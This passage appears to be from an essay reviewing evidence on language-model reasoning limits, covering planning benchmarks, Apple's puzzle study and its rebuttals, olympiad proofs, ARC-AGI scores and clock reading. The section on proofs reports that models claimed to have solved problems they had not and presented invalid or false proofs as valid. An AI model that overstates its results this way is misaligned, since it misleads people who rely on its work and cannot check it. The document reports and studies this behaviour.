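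o1-preview was a big improvement, but it did much worse on longer problems. The researchers gave it 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of 20 to 40 steps. It solved 23.6 percent, and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps. A steady error rate can't explain so large a drop. Even if every problem in the original set had needed only two steps, the accuracy per step implied by a score of 97.8 percent would still give 0.978²⁰, or 64 percent, at 40 steps. Problems with more blocks offer more choices at each step, so the steps themselves were probably harder. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that this early version had a cap on its reasoning, which may have lowered the score.

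They then changed 100 of the short problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview recognized 27 percent of them as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54 percent, and returned an empty plan for the rest. Earlier models almost never recognized an impossible problem. But o1-preview also wrongly labeled 11.5 percent of the solvable problems with random names as impossible.

Kambhampati's group had described chat models as approximate retrievers. After these results, it described o1 as an approximate reasoner, and its remaining objections were to the model's cost and the lack of any guarantee that its plans were valid. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer and was always right. o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group found that o1 did better when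 an outside program checked its plans.

Newer chat models got better at Blocksworld but still depended on familiar names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, solved 92 percent of 300 Blocksworld puzzles but only 18 percent of a version with the names changed. Reasoning models did better on both. One of them, QwQ-32B, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a renamed puzzle.

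The strongest models now solve the original test almost completely. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without any outside planning method. Its scores on the four sets were similar, so it must have solved nearly all the Mystery problems. But PlanBench has been public since 2022, so new models may have seen its problems in training.

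Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, got around this by generating 360 new problems from eight kinds of planning task, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers also ran a version with all the names replaced by random strings. They compared the models with programs that had won the most recent International Planning Competition. The best of these, Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes per problem.

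| System | Solved, plain names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems with random names than with plain ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 percent fewer. On Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 problems with plain names and 31 with random ones, while Scorpion Maidu solved 29.

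Part of Gemini's success with random names may come from memory. In its written reasoning, it often recognized a familiar kind of task, such as Blocksworld, from the structure alone. But it never recognized four of the other kinds, and on those it solved 134 problems with random names, only seven fewer than with plain ones. This is strong evidence against the view that models can only retrieve plans they have seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed about a third of the problems, so planning in general isn't solved. It solved only 16 of 45 problems on planning routes for planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu, and it used vastly more computing power.

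### Apple's four puzzles

Apple's researchers chose puzzles because they could make them longer without changing the rules. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, they varied the number of discs.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them, and have to swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other color. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
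- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver had to interleave two stacks of blocks into one.

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model that R1 is based on. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

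The reasoning models did better than the standard ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. On the other puzzles, some collapsed at sizes that take far fewer moves. Claude with thinking was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but couldn't solve the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. It typically went wrong by the fourth crossing. In Checker Jumping, models collapsed at four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves.

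Shojaee and colleagues also found that models reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, but for less time once the puzzles became too hard, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on what longer reasoning can do.

The most cited finding in "The Illusion of Thinking" is that giving a model the solution method didn't help. When the prompt included a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Following a known method should be much easier than discovering one, so the paper concludes that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps.

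One objection is that the Tower of Hanoi algorithm is in many textbooks, so the models probably knew it already and learned nothing from the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues replied by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied there tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the models still had to do the searching. This result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could follow prescribed steps.

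*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner test. The researchers gave models a ten-disc puzzle with a simple rule for which disc to move at each turn. The position of the last 1 in the turn's number, written in binary, gives the disc. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The researchers labeled the discs in random order so that a memorized solution would be useless, and asked for only the first c moves, with c varying. The results fitted a model in which small random errors add up over the sequence, and the researchers concluded that reasoning had not failed.

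That conclusion is partly a matter of definition. The fit shows that a small chance of error at each move can produce the whole decline, even if the models don't lose track of the method as the puzzle grows. But a model that can't apply a simple rule 1,000 times in a row is still unreliable, and a conventional program would do it perfectly. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that noise builds up over a long run even when only one continuation is possible at each step, so better searching wouldn't prevent this.

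Apple's own figures also roughly fit a steady error rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its attempts with eight discs. If its errors were spread evenly, it made about one error in 150 moves, and at that rate it would solve 3 percent of attempts with nine discs, where R1 collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first error usually came early, after about 100 of the 1,023 moves needed for ten discs. A steady error rate of 1 percent per move would also produce early first errors, half of them within the first 69 moves.

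Shojaee and colleagues had tested a version of this explanation, that long answers fail because each token involves a random choice and some choices are unlucky. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at a setting that always takes the most probable token, and its accuracy collapsed at eight discs, slightly earlier than before. This rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, but errors could still build up because the most probable token can be wrong.

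A steady error rate can't explain the collapse on River Crossing, where a model that could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi failed within four crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training. The kind of error also differs between puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) found that most of the mistakes OpenAI's o4-mini made in the Tower of Hanoi were wrong choices of move. In Checker Jumping, its main problem was writing down the new position correctly after a move, especially when the row contained a long block of checkers of one color. This kind of network is known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, which don't occur in the Tower of Hanoi because its discs are numbered.

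### Did the models run out of room?

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point is that Apple scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved. Apple tested six or more pairs with a boat for three people, but no solution exists for more than five pairs with a boat that size.

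Lawsen also argued that models stopped because their answers would be too long. He cited a replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." An earlier draft of his argument put the limit at six or seven discs, because it mistakenly assumed that the models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step. At about ten tokens per move, eight discs need some 2,600 tokens and ten discs about 10,000, while the models had up to 64,000. Lawsen's corrected estimate raised the limit to 12 or 13 discs. He then argued that models underestimate how much they can write and choose to stop early.

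Some models do stop early, but this can't be the main explanation for the results Apple described. Apple's simulator recorded the first illegal move, which, with eight discs, typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves.

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintained that River Crossing still supported their conclusion, because the models mostly failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved.

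Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both disputes on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length limit on the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. In ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs, the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they struggled from four discs, usually making legal moves back and forth without progress.

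This is good evidence that the length of a single answer didn't cause the collapse. It doesn't show how much of the collapse came from small errors adding up, because eight discs still required 255 correct moves and one mistake in any part ended the attempt. Ten attempts at each size also give only a rough success rate.

The results on River Crossing were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved those with a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a three-person boat, which has very few solutions.

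The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no thought. With four seats, two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, again and again, so nobody is ever apart from their agent. The result still shows that a reasoning model could keep up a simple routine for about 200 steps in 2025, and that length alone doesn't make a puzzle hard. The same model failed at a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, where the solver has to work out which disc goes where at each turn.

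Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution. The simulator accepted any valid solution, and the prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer asks for the shortest. The River Crossing and Blocks World results are still weaker evidence of a general limit than the Tower of Hanoi results, which held up in the replication.

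### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked models for a short program to print the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with what he calls very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He says he couldn't afford enough trials for firm statistics, but he concluded that the models understood the method and had failed only at writing out all the moves.

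Shojaee and colleagues replied that the puzzles were meant to test whether a model can work through a problem itself. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so a model may produce one from memory, which would be little evidence of its ability to reason. They compared the models to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software can do them, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method.

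They are right that a calculator or a program changes what the test measures. They are less convincing when they ask how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be trusted to write complex code or use tools. People often write programs to do things they couldn't do reliably by hand, and Marcus himself has said that many people would make mistakes with eight discs.

The Apple group also appeals to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle used it to argue that following rules perfectly isn't enough for understanding. The group's argument requires that failing to follow rules perfectly shows a lack of understanding, which the thought experiment doesn't support.

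The program is the better way to solve the puzzle, but only a test without tools can show whether the network can keep track of a changing situation over hundreds of steps. That ability matters in practice when no one has written a program for the task, such as when an assistant has to follow a long negotiation. Whether a model with tools still belongs to the current paradigm is a separate dispute.

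Using outside programs still helps some recent models on planning problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning* tested a method built around PDDL, the formal language that conventional planning programs read. With this method, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the four PlanBench sets and more than 90 percent in the fourth. It did much worse without it. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it already scored about 97 percent without the method.

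### Sliding tiles and long multiplication

The 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The solver slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. This never takes more than 31 moves if the solver plays perfectly, far fewer than an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, but each position offers a choice of moves and no simple rule gives the right one. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI, has cited a different sliding puzzle as a surprising AI failure.

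*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random 8-puzzles, without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 percent when the prompt demonstrated a search method on three examples, 22 percent with ordinary worked examples and 8 percent with no examples. Gemini solved one puzzle in its best condition, and Llama solved none. Both failed mainly by making invalid moves, which means they had lost track of the board.

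The researchers then gave the model the current board and a list of legal moves at each turn, asked it to pick one, and updated the board themselves. No model solved any puzzle within the 50-move limit. The models kept returning to earlier positions or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal.

This shows that the models planned badly even when they could see the board, so losing track of it wasn't the only problem. But GPT-5-Thinking had solved 15 of the 50 puzzles when it wrote the whole solution at once, so the move-by-move setting must have made things worse for it. One likely reason is that the model received only the board, the legal moves and its previous move. It had no record of any earlier plan, so it had to plan from scratch each turn. A person with no memory of the last few moves would probably go in circles too. The success rates are also uncertain because there were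 only 50 puzzles. A true rate of 20 or 40 percent could have produced a score of 30 percent.

Long multiplication, like the Tower of Hanoi, has many easy steps and only one right answer. Marcus's 2023 example, 47323 × 19223, takes 25 single-digit products by hand, one for each pairing of a digit from the first number with a digit from the second. Adding them up, with carries, gives 909,690,029. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 products. If a model gets each product right 99.9 percent of the time and makes no mistakes in the additions, it has about a 98 percent chance of solving the first problem and a 67 percent chance of solving the second.

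A model that answers immediately also has to write the first digits before it has worked out the rest, because it writes from left to right but carries move from right to left. A reasoning model can avoid this by writing out the small products first, but errors still build up.

A model can also check its work, which the formula p^L doesn't account for. One way is casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number, then the digits of the sum, until one digit is left. For 47323 this gives 1, and for 19223 it gives 8. Since 1 × 8 = 8, the digits of the answer should also reduce to 8, and those of 909,690,029 do. The check misses a single wrong digit only if a 0 has become a 9 or the reverse. A model that used checks like this and started again when one failed could multiply much longer numbers than its error rate per step would suggest.

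Marcus claimed that no amount of training data would teach a language model to multiply. MathGLM's 70 percent score was weak evidence for this even in 2023, because a model that had learned to multiply but regularly made small slips would also score well below 100 percent. The studies of long puzzles described here don't measure how well 2026 models multiply long numbers without a calculator, so they can't settle whether he was right about them.

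### Newer models

The most direct follow-up to Apple's study is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026). It tested six models released in 2025, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models generally did well on small puzzles, but their performance dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50 percent. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and being good at one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

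Utsho and colleagues argue that a model carrying out a real algorithm should get worse gradually as a puzzle grows, while one relying on patterns should fail abruptly. But they also give the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi as p^L, where p is the accuracy per move and L is the number of moves. Under that formula, any solver that makes occasional mistakes fails abruptly. At 99 percent accuracy per move, the chance of success goes from 73 percent at five discs to 8 percent at eight and less than 1 percent at nine. We therefore can't tell from the sharpness of the drop which kind of solver a model is. Accuracy per move would be more informative, especially whether it falls as the puzzle gets longer.

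No test of Apple's puzzles on GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude Fable models seems to be widely known, with or without tools, although one may exist. With tools, these models would probably succeed, because the models of mid-2025 could already write a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, the result is harder to predict. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator-scheduling task, which is more steps than the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires. This was a single success on a repetitive task, but it shows that a 2025 model could sometimes complete more than 1,000 steps without an error.

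The newest related evidence comes from *PetriBench* (September 2026), which tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. As in the Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to keep track of a position that changes with every move. On one task that requires an exact answer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2 percent at the first of three difficulty levels and 86.2 percent at the third. Claude Opus 5 fell from 95.5 to 72.2 percent. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 64.8 to 22.2 percent, which is closer to the collapse Apple described.

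Those scores are for the "XH" reasoning setting. At the setting below it, Claude Opus 5 scored higher on the hardest problems, at 82 percent.

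## Failures reversed within a year: proofs and grid puzzles

For most of the failures described so far, few researchers have tested the models of 2026, so it is hard to say how far these failures have gone away. Mathematical proofs and Chollet's grid puzzles are exceptions. Testers kept writing new problems of both kinds and giving them to each generation of models, and the best scores rose from almost nothing to nearly full marks, in most cases within about a year.

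### Answers without proofs

By early 2025, reasoning models did about as well as top students on competitions such as the AIME, an American high-school contest in which every answer is a number. But a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). Students qualify for the USAMO through contests like the AIME and must write full proofs for six problems over two days.

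One of the 2025 problems illustrates the difference. It asks for every positive whole number k that makes

[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When n is 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. This rules out the odd numbers, and trying a few more values of n suggests that every even number works. "All even numbers" is correct and would get full marks on a test that checks only answers. At the USAMO, a contestant also has to prove that no value of n, however large, breaks the pattern. Of the 11 models in the study, none averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points for this problem.

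Petrov and colleagues tested the models within hours of the problems' release, giving each model four attempts at each problem. The four judges had all been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two judges graded each problem, and in the first round they did not know which model had written which proof. Of the six models in that round, DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 2.0 points out of 42, just under 5 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9.

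The models usually did the algebra correctly. Their most common error was flawed logic, and they often called a crucial step "trivial" instead of proving it. QwQ, an open model, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the problem above but then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, which a program can check. Students usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. Two attempts by o3 at one problem were exceptions.

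The researchers concluded that language models were far from reasoning rigorously on olympiad problems, and that existing training methods might not be enough for tasks that need logical precision. This is a cautious version of the skeptics' argument from failure.

### Gold by July

Scores began to rise almost at once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or about 25 percent, when the same team tested it. A new version of DeepSeek-R1, released in May, averaged 12.6, or 30 percent. These later results are less reliable because the judges no longer graded fully blind. The new R1 came out two months after the olympiad, so its training data could have included proofs posted online. But it got nearly all its points on the two easiest problems and zero on three of the others, which suggests it wasn't relying on memorized proofs, since those would have helped with the hard problems too.

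An advanced version of Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, enough for a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2025). The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English within the 4.5-hour time limit, and the IMO's graders marked them. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google's systems, which then took two to three days. OpenAI's model also solved five of the six problems, according to GDN Online, but OpenAI did not officially enter and relied on grades from three former medalists.

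The best laboratory systems overcame the failure in four months. Publicly available models took longer and still scored below 40 percent on the 2025 IMO problems. The table shows the change on competitions that were new at the time.

| Competition | Model | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 (March) | DeepSeek-R1, best of the first six | 5% |
| USAMO 2025, tested later | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% |
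| IMO 2025 (July) | Google's advanced Gemini | 83% |
| USAMO 2026 (March) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% |
| USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% |

The 2026 figures come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform that ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT run to test models on new mathematics. A group of models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every one. GPT-5.4's score is more reliable evidence than GPT-5.5's, since GPT-5.5 came out in April, after the problems were public. Scores also varied widely, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, earned less than half the points.

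New competition problems limit contamination because the organizers keep them secret until the day of the contest. Developers can still prepare for this kind of problem. Willison quotes Google's statement that it gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems, though no tools or internet access. Students prepare in a similar way when they practice on past papers. Differences in difficulty from year to year can't plausibly explain a rise from 5 to 95 percent.

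In 2026, AI labs began to announce perfect scores at the IMO. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu was one of them, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. Cheap models can now do well too. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the coding-assistant company Cline reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 problems, one more than the gold medal required. One run doesn't show that the model would regularly reach gold, but a year earlier the best models on sale scored far below the cutoff.

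The strongest models therefore no longer show the failure on olympiad proofs, even on new problems. Research mathematics is harder. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports a result of about a C– in June 2026 on First Proof, a test at that level.

### Proving things that are false

The other weakness that Petrov and colleagues found, presenting invalid proofs as valid, has lasted longer. MathArena tests for it by taking 87 statements from recent research papers, making each one false, for example by reversing an implication, and asking the model to prove it. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't find a proof.

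GPT-5.5 passed 72 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 38 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5 percent. GPT-5.4 had earned 95 percent of the points at the USAMO. The request is misleading, since people rarely ask for a proof of something they know to be false. The models also could not search for the original paper. But a researcher with a wrong conjecture would make the same request, and a convincing but false proof would be worse than no help, particularly to someone who can't check it.

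In the spring of 2026, a model could write almost perfect olympiad proofs and still judge poorly whether a proof was possible. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that this weakness may also be fixed, as the weakness in writing proofs was, although *Beyond Benchmarks* predates GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

Each ARC-AGI task gives the solver a few pairs of small colored grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since every task has its own rule, remembering the answer to one doesn't give the answer to another.

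Chollet introduced the test in 2019, and for years the results fitted his view that language models can't work out something new. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), he said scores took four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. Models improved greatly at most other tasks in that time.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way GPT models never had, and that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI.

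OpenAI had trained this o3 on the test's public training tasks, which limits what the result shows. The scored tasks had different rules, so the model could not have memorized the answers, but the puzzles were of the same kind. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. The released o3 scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles that came out that spring. A skeptic could fairly say the ability was narrower than the December scores suggested.

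AI models nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months after its release. The winner of the 2025 competition, which rewards cheap open solutions, reached 24 percent at $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Results* lists much higher scores for commercial models, with GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November.

### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by playing. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve every game in the test.

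The score depends on how efficiently the player learns as well as on whether it wins. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), testers compare the number of actions a model needs for each level with a human baseline, which is the median among the people who completed that level in a trial with about 500 members of the public. A model that finishes a level after a lot of trial and error gets little credit. A level can earn between 0 and 115 percent, and the total, averaged over all the games, can't exceed 100 percent.

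When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

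ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than at its highest reasoning setting in the Standard harness.

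OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair.

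The adapter seems better for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to succeed in it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports mistakenly mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8, still a huge gain in two months.

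In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could win the games, but its own test showed otherwise. People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay human testers for more than 1,000 completed games at ARC Prize's rates of about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed.

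The latest scores in ARC Prize's table, all from November 2026, are 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 for GPT-6.2. The table doesn't list the harness, but its figures for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 match the adapter results. Some other new models still fail badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

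### Replacing a beaten test

| Version | Early score | Later score | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024) | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | About 3% (o3) | 92.5% (GPT-5.6, July 2026) | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | About 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under six months |

Each time models did well, a harder version became the main test. One reading is that skeptics moved the target, a complaint that comes up in Hacker News discussions of the test. If a low score on the first version showed that language models couldn't adapt to anything new, a high score should have counted against that view, and a new test shouldn't restore it.

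The third version, ARC-AGI-3, strengthens this complaint because it tests different abilities. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal, and a static puzzle with all its examples visible requires little of this. Inkling 2 Small's scores also suggest that the two tests measure different abilities. A failure on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a new finding about models and can't be used to defend an earlier claim about grid puzzles.

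ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and describes the ARC-AGI series as repeated measurement of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On this definition, no single test could show that the gap had closed. Models might master grid puzzles and still be much worse than people at learning a game, so it makes sense to test the game next. ARC Prize also said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It was already building that version in 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 had solved only 24 percent of the tasks, so it wasn't just reacting to models beating the earlier test.

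The second reading better explains why ARC Prize replaces its tests. Researchers with no stake in the skeptics' argument also routinely replace theirs. MathArena, for example, has dropped most of the competitions it began with because models now score too high on them for the results to be informative.

But the low first score on each new version is weak evidence of a built-in limit, because the designers look for tasks that current models fail, so the score would start low even if models were improving quickly. MathArena openly built its Apex set from 12 competition problems that none of the models it tried in August 2025 could solve. By May 2026 the best model scored 80 percent.

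*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, took poor results on interactive tests as a sign of "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities." Six months later, Astra was exploring more efficiently than the typical person in the trial. The survey was right that the models failed, but it had no good evidence that the cause was fundamental.

How long each version of the test lasts is more informative than its starting scores. The times in the table fall steeply, but there are only three, and companies have put far more money and attention into the later tests. The olympiads are better evidence in one respect, because their organizers write problems to challenge students and don't select them for defeating models. The standard stayed roughly the same between 2025 and 2026, while models went from failing it to scoring nearly perfectly.

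One part of Chollet's case still holds. Until recently, it was possible to find tasks that ordinary people could do and the best models could not. ARC Prize has called this principle "easy for humans, hard for AI." It says it is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and open-ended innovation, which most people would also find hard. If the next version tests them, a low score will no longer show that models lack an ability ordinary people have.

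## Images, invented facts and easy questions

In September 2025, Alek Safar applied the principle of "easy for humans, hard for AI" to analog clocks with a test called ClockBench. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the five people who took it read the clocks correctly 89.1 percent of the time. The best of 11 models scored 13.3 percent. Models have since become much better at reading clocks, but they are still far worse than people. They also still invent facts and get easy questions wrong, though less often than in 2024.

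### Counting overlapping circles

Most chatbots now accept pictures as well as text. Usually, a network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers, which the language model receives much as it receives text tokens. Developers often train the encoder to match pictures with their captions. A caption may mention a wall clock or some rings, but it rarely gives the angle of a line or the exact place where two shapes meet, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve those details. As with the letters in "strawberry", the model may have to answer questions about details that its input barely records.

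The best-known early test is *Vision language models are blind* (2024). Its seven tasks are trivial for people, such as saying whether two lines cross. Four leading models of the time averaged less than 60 percent accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 75 percent.

One task was to count overlapping shapes. Models could already count circles that didn't touch, so the researchers drew five to nine overlapping circles in two rows, like the Olympic logo. They varied the size, color and line thickness, then did the same with pentagons, making 480 images in total. The researchers suspected that models see such pictures as if blurred and can't trace an outline past the point where it crosses another.

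This guess fits the way models receive pictures. If the circles are apart, each fills its own group of squares, and the model only has to count the groups. If they overlap, one square may contain arcs from two circles, and the model has to work out which arcs across many squares belong to the same circle.

*Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) objected that the models were not truly blind and could do much better at simple geometry. In its tests, a model described each picture in words, then answered the question from that description. This raised scores overall, but the gain on counting was too small to distinguish from chance. Spelling out "strawberry" helps a model count letters because it puts every letter in the text, but describing nine overlapping circles helps only if the model saw all nine.

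### Reading a clock

Reading a clock takes several steps. As Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) explains, the reader has to find the hands, tell the hour hand from the minute hand, estimate the angle of each and combine the two into a time. At h hours and m minutes, the hands have turned clockwise from 12 by

hour hand = 30h + m/2 degrees

minute hand = 6m degrees

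At 5:45, the hour hand is at 172.5 degrees, just before the 6, and the minute hand is at 270 degrees, on the 9. Misjudging the minute hand by 6 degrees changes the answer by one minute, but confusing the hands can change it by hours.

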